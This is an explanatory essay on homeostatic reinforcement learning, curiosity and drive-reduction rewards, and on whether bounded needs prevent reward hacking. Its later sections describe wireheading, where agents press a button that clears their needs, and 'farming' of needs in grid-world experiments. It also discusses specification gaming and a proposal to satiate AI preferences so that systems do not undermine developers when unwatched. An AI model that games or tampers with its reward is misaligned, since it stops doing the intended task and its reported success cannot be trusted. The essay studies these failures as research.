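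The researchers trained robots with three levels of curiosity. Some had none, some were curious about what they saw, touched and felt in the arm, and some were also curious about the voice. Each increase in curiosity improved performance. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41 per cent for the robots without curiosity. Halfway through training, the curious robots often seemed to play with the objects instead of doing as they were told.

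With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent. So curiosity roughly halved the training needed, but the robots could learn without it. The range of commands also mattered. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, even fully curious robots carried out 29 per cent of untrained commands.

Tinker and colleagues describe curiosity and random movement as working together, but this comparison varied only curiosity. The robots without curiosity still got the bonus for random movement. The researchers rely on their earlier maze experiments for the claim that the combination is important.

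In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, making them exceptions to the general rule. Nine of the ten robots first got these exceptions right, then got worse as they learned the rule, and later improved again, much as children say "went", then "goed", then "went". The average success rate on the exceptions was still only 51 per cent, so few of the robots had mastered them.

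### Wants, curiosity or only learning?

| System | What did it act to bring about? | Did it seek information? | Did success at the task keep it going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain cultures | Hits, or perhaps predictable stimulation | Not tested | No |
| Cultures that separated mixed signals | Nothing | No | No |
| Simulated Pong player without a goal | Clear observations | Yes, in effect | No |
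| Simulated agents that planned backwards | States the researchers chose | Yes, in the maze | No |
| Crane robot | Actions the researchers rewarded | Yes | No |

DishBrain comes closest to testing whether living tissue can acquire a want. But strengthened connections could produce longer rallies without anything like a goal. Experimenters could adapt the lever test for rats by teaching the culture, outside the game, that noise now follows the burst it normally gets after a hit. If it then played worse from the first few balls, that would suggest it had been playing for the burst. Since the cultures seem to forget between sessions, they might not be able to pass this test.

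The crane robot is the best test of curiosity, because the researchers removed the curiosity and measured what was lost. But they had built that curiosity in as a bonus added to the reward, whereas the infant with a self-prior formed its preferences partly from its own experience. The experiment in which neurons separated mixed signals tested only learning.

None of these systems kept itself going by doing its task. Each living neuron maintained itself, but researchers supplied and replaced the nutrient fluid however well the culture played. The robot had no battery to run down, and each attempt ended after 30 steps if it hadn't already succeeded. Even the enactivists' simulated bacteria come closer, since where they swim determines whether their simulated metabolism continues. An experimenter could make a culture's survival depend on its play by releasing glucose only after hits, though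 the neurons might run short too slowly for the culture to link the shortage to a missed ball.

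## What do reinforcement learners do when reward means relief of a need?

Simulating a body that runs down is easier than rationing the glucose of living neurons, and researchers can reward a learning program whenever it relieves one of the simulated body's needs. Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning is a promising place to try this because it is already closer to the enactive view than most of AI. A reinforcement learner gathers its own experience by acting, whereas most other systems learn from data that people have collected. In an example they borrow, a system that only watches video of traffic lights can learn to predict that yellow follows green, but this doesn't help it when the light breaks and somebody has to stop the traffic.

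Rafiee and Sutton also say the match is only partial. In most reinforcement learners, perception is still a step that comes before action, and designers treat the body as an implementation detail. The largest gap is still that the designer defines success by writing the reward. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a software agent with tools could count as having a body, and what self-maintenance could mean for a machine, but leave both questions open.

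Homeostatic reinforcement learning is the most developed answer so far, although the neuroscientists who proposed it mainly wanted to explain animals. It keeps the usual learning algorithms but changes where the reward comes from.

### Reward as relief

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learners. An agent's internal state is a list of the quantities its body regulates, such as glucose and temperature, and its set point is the list of their ideal values. The drive is a single number that measures how far apart the two are:

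D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity, h₁* is its ideal level, and n and m are constants that shape the drive. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D before − D after

If n and m are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the internal state and the set point. Suppose an agent needs food and water, and eats a meal of 4 units.

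| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short of food | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 short of food, 3 short of water | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Full, 3 short of water | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The value of a meal depends on the agent's needs. It is worth less to the thirsty agent because thirst remains after the hunger has gone, and it punishes the full agent because it pushes the food level past the set point. Older models calculated reward by multiplying the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin instead predict that a meal's value rises with its size and then falls. If an agent is 4 units short of food and needs nothing else, a meal of 8 units is worth nothing because it leaves the agent as far above the set point as it was below.

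Animals work harder for food when they are hungrier, but an agent whose drive is straight-line distance does not. If food is its only need, a snack of 1 unit is worth 1 whether the agent is 4 units short or 2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall, so the snack is worth 7 when the agent is 4 short and 3 when it is 2 short. The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. When it is 4 short, 2 units for certain are worth 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 8 on average. In a simulation with two places that gave the same amount on average, the agent learned to prefer the less risky one.

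The condition on m makes needs compete. If m is 1, the needs add up, and thirst has no effect on the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in animals. For example, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

They also propose that drive is the same as surprise in active inference, which is the negative log-probability of being in a state. On this reading, an agent with a drive of 5 is in a state about 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵) as probable as its set point. A homeostatic learner and an active inference agent can therefore have exactly the same preferences, and the question of who chose them arises for both.

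### Why seeking relief keeps the body stable

If relief is rewarding, it might seem that an agent should starve itself in order to enjoy its next meal more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it should not, provided it discounts future rewards. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

In this sum, D₁ appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens at every later step, so the total equals

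D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it earns the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of drives as low as possible.

Suppose an agent with a drive of 4 can either eat now or let its drive rise to 8 and eat at the next step. Without discounting, both plans give a total reward of 4, because the punishment for getting hungrier cancels the extra relief. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, eating now gives 4, but waiting gives only −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2.

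Keramati and Gutkin conclude that this explains why animals discount the future. That conclusion is less well supported than the proof, because discounting is necessary only if reward is a *change* in drive. An agent punished at every step by the size of its drive would have a reason to stay near its set point even without discounting. But if the agent can die, death ends the punishments, so an agent that expected to stay hungry might do better by dying. If reward is relief, an agent gains nothing by dying hungry and loses the relief it could still have had. This may be one reason why rewards based on the change in drive worked best of the definitions compared in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021).

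The proof covers only lives that end at the set point, so it doesn't show that a learner will survive long enough to learn. Keramati and Gutkin tested this separately with a simulated agent that could move its internal state one unit up or down at each step. The agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge, and in a million steps it never went more than 40 units from it. Every step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, so the agent learned to turn back without having to reach the extremes.

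This is an advantage over Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent, which was indifferent between all energy levels above zero and needed a large penalty for death. It also resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity, because the agent registers that it is drifting in the wrong direction before it breaks down. But the drive measures distance from an ideal and doesn't specify where breakdown occurs. When Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. If bodies had failed at 50, at least one agent would have died while learning.

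### Warming up before the cold

Ethanol lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, always after the same cue. The rats' temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop shrank over the next week until it disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

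Hull's original theory can't explain this, since a rat at its normal temperature has no drive to reduce. A reinforcement learner can, because it values an action by everything that follows. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up and, like the rats, became too warm when the ethanol did not come. Keramati and Gutkin add that theories such as incentive salience, in which the body's *present* state scales the attraction of a cue, have difficulty explaining the response, because nothing is wrong with the rat's body when the cue appears. The simulated task was easy, since one of only two responses was right. The simulation shows that seeking relief could select the warming response, but not how a rat comes to have that response available.

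Other experiments suggest that an animal's reward is an estimate of relief, not the relief itself. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, though that water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from taste and other sensations in the mouth, as a forecast of what a drink or a meal will do. The body's actual water level then determines when the animal stops drinking. A forecast lets the animal learn without waiting for digestion, but it can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Reward may also depend on more than taste. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, cites an experiment in which mice learned to prefer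 fluids that rehydrated the body better.

Salt is a useful test because its value depends heavily on the body's state. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal how much better an outcome is than the animal expected. If reward is relief, these neurons should respond more strongly to the taste of salt when the animal lacks sodium. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) use the theory to explain dopamine responses that depend on both taste and the need for sodium. This supports the idea that bodily needs affect learning, though a simpler model that multiplied the value of salt by the shortage of sodium would make a similar prediction.

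Keramati and Gutkin suggest a sharper test, in which an animal gets 1 gram of food for each press of a lever until the experimenter cuts this to 0.125 grams. In older feedback models, the animal acts whenever its food level drops below the set point, so it should switch directly to a faster, steady rate of pressing. A homeostatic learner still expects the old amount, so it should wait its usual time, find that one press is no longer enough, press many times in a burst, and only then settle into a steady rate.

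One of the paper's reviewers at eLife objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin give their simulated agents a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. The agents then eat past the set point, as people do, but by adding the bonus Keramati and Gutkin concede that some wanting doesn't come from need. They also say that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards without a known regulatory system, such as company or novelty, so it doesn't explain curiosity for its own sake.

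The 2025 review mentions proposals to treat financial goals as set points too. This would extend the theory to many more wants, but it would weaken the link with survival, because a person's body doesn't break down when she misses a savings target.

### Learning to walk because of hunger

An agent in the original theory could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever, because its body changed only when it acted. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, pointed this out and gave their agent a body that keeps drifting away from its ideal state. The agent also gets tired, and when it is too tired it must rest before it can perform some actions. It senses only how far each bodily quantity is from its set point and has to learn from experience how its body works. In simulations, it learned to look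 after itself.

Naoto Yoshida and his colleagues have combined the theory with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks handle many sensations and movements at once. In early work, Yoshida (2018) derived the reward from the agent's probability of survival, and the agents learned to eat food and avoid poison. The later work is more ambitious because the agents start without knowing how to move.

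Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food, each colour supplying a different nutrient. Both nutrients ran down steadily. An animal that started at its set point and ate nothing would die after about five and a half minutes of simulated time, and one ball put off a shortage of its nutrient by about half a minute. Eating too much could also kill the animal. Its main reward was the reduction in drive, with no bonus for moving or approaching food. It learned to walk, find food and choose the colour it was short of.

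Yoshida and colleagues then asked whether different bodies would produce different wants under the same reward. Biologists have studied how animals, including locusts, compromise when the only food available has the wrong balance of nutrients. Some overeat one nutrient to get closer to their target for the other, and others stop sooner. Yoshida's team trained simulated animals with three kinds of metabolism, then gave them only unbalanced food.

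| Metabolism | How the animals compromised |
|---|---|
| The two nutrients are independent | They came as close as possible to both targets |
| A surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other | They ate as much too much of one as too little of the other |
| The body discards any surplus of one nutrient and never runs short of it | They ate until they had enough of the other |

These patterns match three that biologists have described. The last result is almost built into the model, since a nutrient whose level never changes can't affect the drive. The second is more impressive, because the researchers programmed how the body converts nutrients and the eating pattern followed from that. But they averaged only the animals that survived the whole test, so the results describe the successful ones.

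The reward also included small penalties for leaning over and for using force, which the researchers added to make training easier, so it was not purely relief. The penalties gave the animal a slight reason to stay upright that had nothing to do with food. A simulation can leave out the wear and noise of a physical body, but the 2025 review reports that a version of homeostatic learning has also worked on a real robot.

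Need can also lead to exploration without any reward for information. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* argues that an agent with a memory might develop exploration and a model of its world as by-products of keeping itself stable. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested part of this idea. The agent could rest or try one of three places, only one of which held food, and the food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. Without food, an agent that started at its set point would die in about 20 steps. Training taught the agent how to search, and Yoshida then stopped changing its network. When the food moved, the agent used its memory to notice and tried other places until it found the food again. A version that couldn't sense which action it had just taken did not survive long, because it couldn't connect a rise in energy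 with the place it had chosen.

This agent explored only in a limited sense. It searched when its supply failed, much as Egbert's simulated bacteria did. When it was full, it had no reason to check the other places, because every action except resting carried a small penalty. Nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to seek information it couldn't use.

### One learner for each need

An agent with a single drive must combine all its needs into one number before it learns anything. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this with giving each need its own learner. The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, and their internal level of each resource fell slowly. One agent had a single large network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four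 smaller networks with the same total number of adjustable connections, and each learned from only one need. At every step, each small network rated the possible moves, and the agent made the move with the highest total rating.

The agent with a single learner did well only after a long initial period of random moves. The agent with four learners did at least as well with almost no random moves. When hunger led it to the food corner, the learner for water also learned what was there. The agent therefore explored for one need while satisfying a different one, which is another way to explore without curiosity.

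Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above its set point of 5, so that no action could change it. The agent with four learners kept meeting its other three needs, while the agent with a single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Part of this failure may come from the drive formula rather than from having only one learner. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, the setting that makes needs compete. If all the other needs are satisfied, making up a 1-unit food shortage gives a reward of 1. If another level is stuck 15 units too high, the same food gives about 0.002. The combined reward therefore barely reflected the needs the agent could still do something about. A fairer comparison would also have tested a single learner whose needs were simply added together.

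The same competition helped to explain why hungry animals lose interest in sex, so it can't be a mere flaw in the theory. An animal benefits from attending to its most urgent need only as long as it can do something about it. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other environments and more needs in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*. Separate learners coped better with changing worlds and kept their advantage as the number of needs grew. The researchers suggest that this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves. That is speculative, but the result shows that an agent with several needs doesn't have to reduce them to a single reward.

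### What does the designer still choose?

Homeostatic learning leaves the designer less to specify than an ordinary reward does. The designer didn't have to specify that red balls were good or that the four-legged animal should walk. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues say the complexity of the reward has been "outsourced" to the body and its surroundings. The animal learned what to want from what its body needed, unlike a chess program or the can-collecting robot.

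The agent could learn to meet its needs only because a designer had already decided that relief was good. If an engineer reversed the sign of the reward, an agent with the same algorithm and body would learn to starve itself, however realistic that body was. Likewise, the robot would have learned to drain its battery if a flat battery had earned it +3.

The designer also chooses the set points. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, argue that homeostatic parameters "are not arbitrarily defined", because the agent's viability depends on them. This is partly right for a physical robot. It will stop if its battery runs out, and its motors will fail if they get too hot, whatever set points the designer chooses. But these facts only fix the limits within which the robot can work. The designer still chooses a set point within those limits,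 and could have the robot keep its battery at 50 per cent or at 90.

The designer of a simulation also chooses the limits. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues let each nutrient vary between −1 and 1 and put the set point at 0. If they had put it at 0.95, the animal's needs would have been the same, but it would have tried to keep its nutrients just below the level at which it dies from overeating.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution shaped the set points of real animals. They also discuss a rival view, that the body has no set point. Its weight, for example, may settle where the processes that raise it balance those that lower it. They reply that one can always describe such a balance *as if* it had a set point. This is mathematically valid, but a set point defined this way is a poor guide to what the body needs, because a body can settle at a weight that damages its health.

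Someone must also decide which quantities count. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, suggests energy, heat, strain on the motors and the machine's own uncertainty, each with a range in which it should stay. A machine that also has a job to do would then receive

reward = task reward − λ × (cost of leaving the safe ranges)

where the designer sets λ, the weight of the machine's own condition. Candia-Rivera hopes that success at the task could then never make up for serious damage. With a fixed λ and a limited cost, however, it could. If λ is 1 and overheating costs 5, a task worth 6 is still worth overheating for. Candia-Rivera accepts that the objectives of such machines remain "externally imposed by design".

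Even with well-chosen quantities, a simulated need may differ from a real one because neglecting it doesn't weaken the agent. Yoshida and Man say that a homeostatic agent should be vulnerable, meaning that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". The four-legged animal was not vulnerable, because its nutrient levels had no effect on its strength, and it could walk as well just before it starved as after a meal. Laurencon's agent came closer, because tiredness limited what it could do.

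Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, applied the idea to the learner itself. Their network classified handwritten digits, and the digits raised or lowered the rate at which it learned. It could use its own classifications to regulate itself, so recognising digits correctly mattered for its ability to keep learning. This is closer to self-maintenance than a falling energy score is, because the process at risk is learning itself. But the researchers chose which digits would help or harm, and a network that stops learning doesn't decay, because its connections remain stored in a file.

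Most simulated agents also get another life after they die, which no organism does. Training the four-legged animal took about 150 million steps, or nearly three months of simulated time. Whenever it died, the program put a new body in the field with both nutrients close to their set points, and the same network went on learning.

The designer has to program the learning algorithm not to count this restart as relief. The animal received a reward of about 5 for raising a nutrient from 0.3 below its set point to 0.2 below. If the program had treated death and restart as an ordinary step, the animal would have received more than 90 for starving to death.

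## Can an agent satisfy its needs without doing what they are for?

An animal that starved itself to collect the reward for a restart would be reward hacking, the AI safety term for exploiting a reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Some AI safety researchers still consider needs safer than most rewards, because a need can be satisfied.

### Why needs looked safe

A robot that earns a point for every coin always has a reason to collect another one, and it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. An agent that eats only to relieve hunger has no reason to eat more once it is full. *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) argues that evolution had to limit eating because, although food is usually good for an animal, one that ate as much as it could during a glut might die. Hunger provides this limit, since each meal makes the next one less rewarding until eating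 more becomes unpleasant. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* adds that an agent with limited, easily met goals has much less reason to seek power.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turns this argument into a set of tests. Because the goals are limited, an agent gains little from extreme actions. It also has several needs, so if it has plenty of food but too little water, it still loses points. Pihlakas concludes that specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but not its purpose, "should not be possible" in these tests.

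The agents moved on a grid with five by five open squares. Pihlakas trained nine versions of standard reinforcement learners for about a million steps each and compared their average scores with the scores from random moves and handwritten rules.

| Test | Random moves | Best learner | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Food must stay in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | 8.2 |
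| Food and drink must both stay in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | 16.1 |

The best learners collected food as well as the handwritten rules did, but none could keep a food level in range. These agents lost points, so their failure doesn't refute the claim that an agent can't gain by gaming its reward. But an agent may behave badly even when doing so doesn't increase its reward.

Language models can fail in a similar way. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models from 2024 to keep a drifting quantity within 10 units of a target for 100 steps. A model earned a point for each unit it added, but being 20 units above the target lost it 200. The models often did well for tens of steps and then began to add far too much, even though they could see all their past losses. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs, and they suggest that the models may have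 been imitating their own earlier choices.

### A button that fills every need

A more direct test gives an agent a way to satisfy its needs without doing what they are for. Using it would be a form of wireheading, which means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the brain's reward centre. He compares this with a "delusion box", which lets an agent raise its reward by changing what it observes. Ring and Orseau, who imagined the box in 2011, showed that reinforcement learners would choose to use it.

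In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether an agent would still wirehead if tampering could earn only a limited amount. The main task, DoorKey, comes from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns almost 1 if the agent is quick, and 0.1 if it takes all 640 steps.

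The agent also has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening or closing a door lowers that need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three numbers, so it starts at 0.75, and the agent's reward for relief is the fall in drive. Metoyer chose these needs because meeting them leads the agent towards the key and the door. They aren't needs in the sense used so far, since nothing happens to the agent if it neglects them.

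One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that set all three needs to zero. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time near the end of training.

PPO learns from how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. A setting called normalisation rescales these differences within each small batch of experience, so small differences can have a large effect if the batch contains no large ones. The second task, KeyCorridor, required the agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

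| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. Without the button, the needs helped. With normalisation on, agents that got only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs, and adding the slowly growing needs raised this to 20. Adding the button as well, which let agents fill their needs without solving the task, lowered it to 1, a worse result than with no needs.

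### Solving the task still paid more

The agents were not giving up the task for a larger reward. Without discounting, the intermediate drives in Keramati and Gutkin's sum cancel out, so the total reward for relief is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. Discounting future rewards can't raise this limit. After one press, further presses only recover reward the agent has since lost. At the slower growth rate, for example, 16 steps raise each need from 0 to 0.1. The agent loses 0.03 in reward over those steps, and the next press restores it.

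An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75, while one that reaches it also gets the task reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task by searching for good routes. At the growth rates used with the button, every layout had a solution worth at least 1.46 after discounting. In the best solutions, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task.

This comparison is closer when needs grow quickly, because they rise while the agent walks. At the fastest rate tried, 1/20 per step, the shortest route in DoorKey was worth no more than 0.75 in 35 of the 200 layouts. In all 35, the agent could get more than 0.75 by dropping the key once on the way and picking it up again.

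The limit exists only because the agent loses reward when its needs grow. If Metoyer had rewarded relief without penalizing growth, an agent could have gained reward by neglecting its needs. It could have waited until all three needs reached 1 and then pressed the button for a reward of 3. At the slower growth rate, it could have done this about four times in an episode, for a total of about 12.

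### Why did the learner fail?

The agents chose almost at random among their seven actions, rather than discovering the button and pressing it compulsively, as "wireheading" suggests. They pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster, compared with 14 per cent for purely random choice. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

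These agents still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum possible relief, because even occasional presses kept their needs close to zero. Needs this low probably gave the agents much less guidance, because picking up the key earns 0.25 when the need to pick things up is at 0.5, but almost nothing just after a press.

This would explain why the needs stopped helping, but not why the agents did worse than agents without needs. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing at the right time kept the agents from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 steps, but hardly any learned to do it again. Metoyer had expected that at least a fifth of the agents that failed would first partly learn the task and then lose it. Only 7 of 77 did, so the button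 seems to have kept agents from learning the task more often than it drew them away after they had learned it.

The experiments don't test this explanation. If normalisation is why the small rewards drown out the large one, turning it off should help. But without normalisation, agents that got only the task reward also failed every run of DoorKey, so the comparison can't show whether the button did any harm. PPO also gives a small bonus for varied actions, and Metoyer did not test whether a different bonus would change the result. Another kind of learner, especially one that plans, might press the button once and then walk to the goal.

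### Charging for each press

Metoyer then made each press cost something. These runs used DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

All 20 agents solved the task when each button press carried a penalty of 0.1, although Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would. This is probably because an agent that acts at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, which loses it 9.1, far more than the 0.75 it can earn from relief. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed about 27 times per episode and lost only 0.27. The agents with the 0.1 penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a button.

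A designer can penalize a learner for pressing a button that gives false relief only if she knows the button exists, and then she can usually remove it. The result is more useful as a measure of how large the penalty must be before the learner returns to its task.

Giving an agent what it wants without requiring work in return may sometimes be a good idea. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things their developers didn't intend them to want, such as a high score, if these take few resources to provide and nobody catches the system undermining its developers. It compares such a system to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer for food but loses interest in the trainer if it finds a spilled stash. A fed dog might be more helpful when the trainer isn't watching. Redwood Research accepts that a satisfied system might also try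 less hard, and suggests adding a small bonus for good work. Metoyer's agents don't directly test this proposal because they were learning a task from scratch, whereas the proposal concerns systems that already know how to do their work.

### Farming a need

An agent can also exploit its needs without tampering with the reward signal. It might repeatedly drop the key and pick it up, because each pick-up relieves a need. Metoyer calls this farming. It differs from wireheading because the agent repeats a real event in the world instead of changing the number that the event was supposed to change.

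In DoorKey without the button and with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The farmers that Metoyer examined, from runs at 1/20, kept the need to pick things up low while the need to open doors stayed at its maximum. Their total reward for relief was between −1.3 and −1.5, far less than they could have got by solving the task.

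The limit on relief seems to give some protection against farming. When normalisation was off, no agent farmed its needs. But when Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed reward for each event, agents farmed it in all 20 runs, picking up objects about 297 times per episode.

Metoyer registered 94 predictions, grouped them into 23 hypotheses and found no support for 9 of the hypotheses. One used a formula for how tempting farming would be, but the formula did not predict how many agents farmed. Another was that agents started farming before they had found the goal. If so, starting them near the goal early in training should have prevented farming, but 10 of 20 agents farmed with that start, compared with 9 of 20 without it. Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor, where agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training but had stopped by the end. Finally, needs that kept growing were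 expected to speed up learning, but agents whose needs never grew learned just as fast.

One prediction about curiosity succeeded when Metoyer compared agents that had only a need for new views with agents that got an ordinary novelty bonus. In DoorKey, agents with the bonus solved 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the need solved 11 when the need grew very slowly and none when it grew faster.

### Sweeteners, painkillers and electrodes

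Animals can also get relief that doesn't help their bodies. A runner who takes a painkiller for a broken foot feels better and may keep running on it, though the pain would have made her rest. Saccharin works differently, because it makes the forecast from taste wrong but leaves the shortage of energy unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues say that an animal may learn such forecasts by correcting its errors, and with saccharin the body still has the information it needs to make the correction. Metoyer's button is more like the painkiller, because it removes the signal that something still needs attention.

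Some drugs may also change the need itself. Yoshida and colleagues cite a model of cocaine addiction that extends homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which simulated users take more and more of the drug. Set points can move in such an extension, and if each dose moves the set point further away, the user soon has a new shortage to relieve, so meeting the need no longer ends the drug-taking.

In all these cases, the agent gets relief without doing what the need is for. Natural selection gave hunger its function of getting an animal fed. The needs of Metoyer's agents were for finding the key and the door only because the experimenter intended them to be. Measured by the agents' own drive, the button worked almost perfectly. An agent that must eat to survive can also fail by dying, if false relief replaces food for long enough.

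### Would it help if false relief could kill?

Suppose Metoyer's agent had an energy store that only food behind the locked door could refill. The button would still clear its needs, but an agent that relied on the button would run out of energy and die. That risk would make the agent precarious, at least within the simulation.

The agent would probably learn very little from death alone. An agent that keeps pressing has already collected nearly all the relief it can get. By dying, it loses only the reward for reaching the goal, which it was rarely earning. A dead agent also can't learn from its mistake unless the program puts the same network into a new body, as in Yoshida's simulations.

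An agent would learn better from gradual weakness, if it could sense the weakness and lost reward because of it. But the harm would have to follow fairly quickly. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Metoyer used, a loss 100 steps later counts for 37 per cent of its size, and a loss 500 steps later for less than 1 per cent. The damage from many drugs also comes late.

Real animals are precarious, meaning they must keep acting to stay alive, but this doesn't always stop them from pursuing rewards that don't keep them alive. In a 1965 experiment, rats had a limited time each day to press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some chose the stimulation and starved. Their ancestors had never experienced such stimulation, so natural selection could not have made them avoid it.

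Precariousness could still have one advantage over a charge for each press. The designer has to attach the charge to a particular button, whereas an energy store runs down whatever trick the agent uses to feel full. An experiment could test whether this matters by training three groups of agents in DoorKey, all with the button and with food behind the door:

- The first group has no energy store.
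- The second group has a store that the button can't fill. As it runs low, the agent's movements fail more often, and the agent can sense this and loses reward.
- The third group has no store but pays for each press, at a price that costs it as much reward as weakness costs the second group.

Once the second and third groups had learned the task, the experimenter would add another button that also cleared the needs but carried no penalty. If the second group kept fetching food while the third switched to the new button, precariousness would have had an effect that an ordinary penalty did not. If both groups switched equally, the energy store would have acted only as a more elaborate penalty. The experimenter should also try a button that hides the weakness as well as the needs, as a painkiller would. The second group would then have no warning before it died, and would probably fail as Metoyer's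 agents did.

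## Do language-model agents want anything if they have no body to maintain?

The agents that most people use today have no energy store, real or simulated. They run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model can work on a single task for hours if it has a web browser and programming tools. It wants to finish the task in the sense used so far, because it acts to finish it. But nothing in the model breaks down if it fails, so on the enactive account the goal isn't its own.

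### Nothing at stake

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) checks language models against the three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*, an earlier paper that Barandiaran co-wrote. It concludes that the models fail two of the conditions and partly fail the third.

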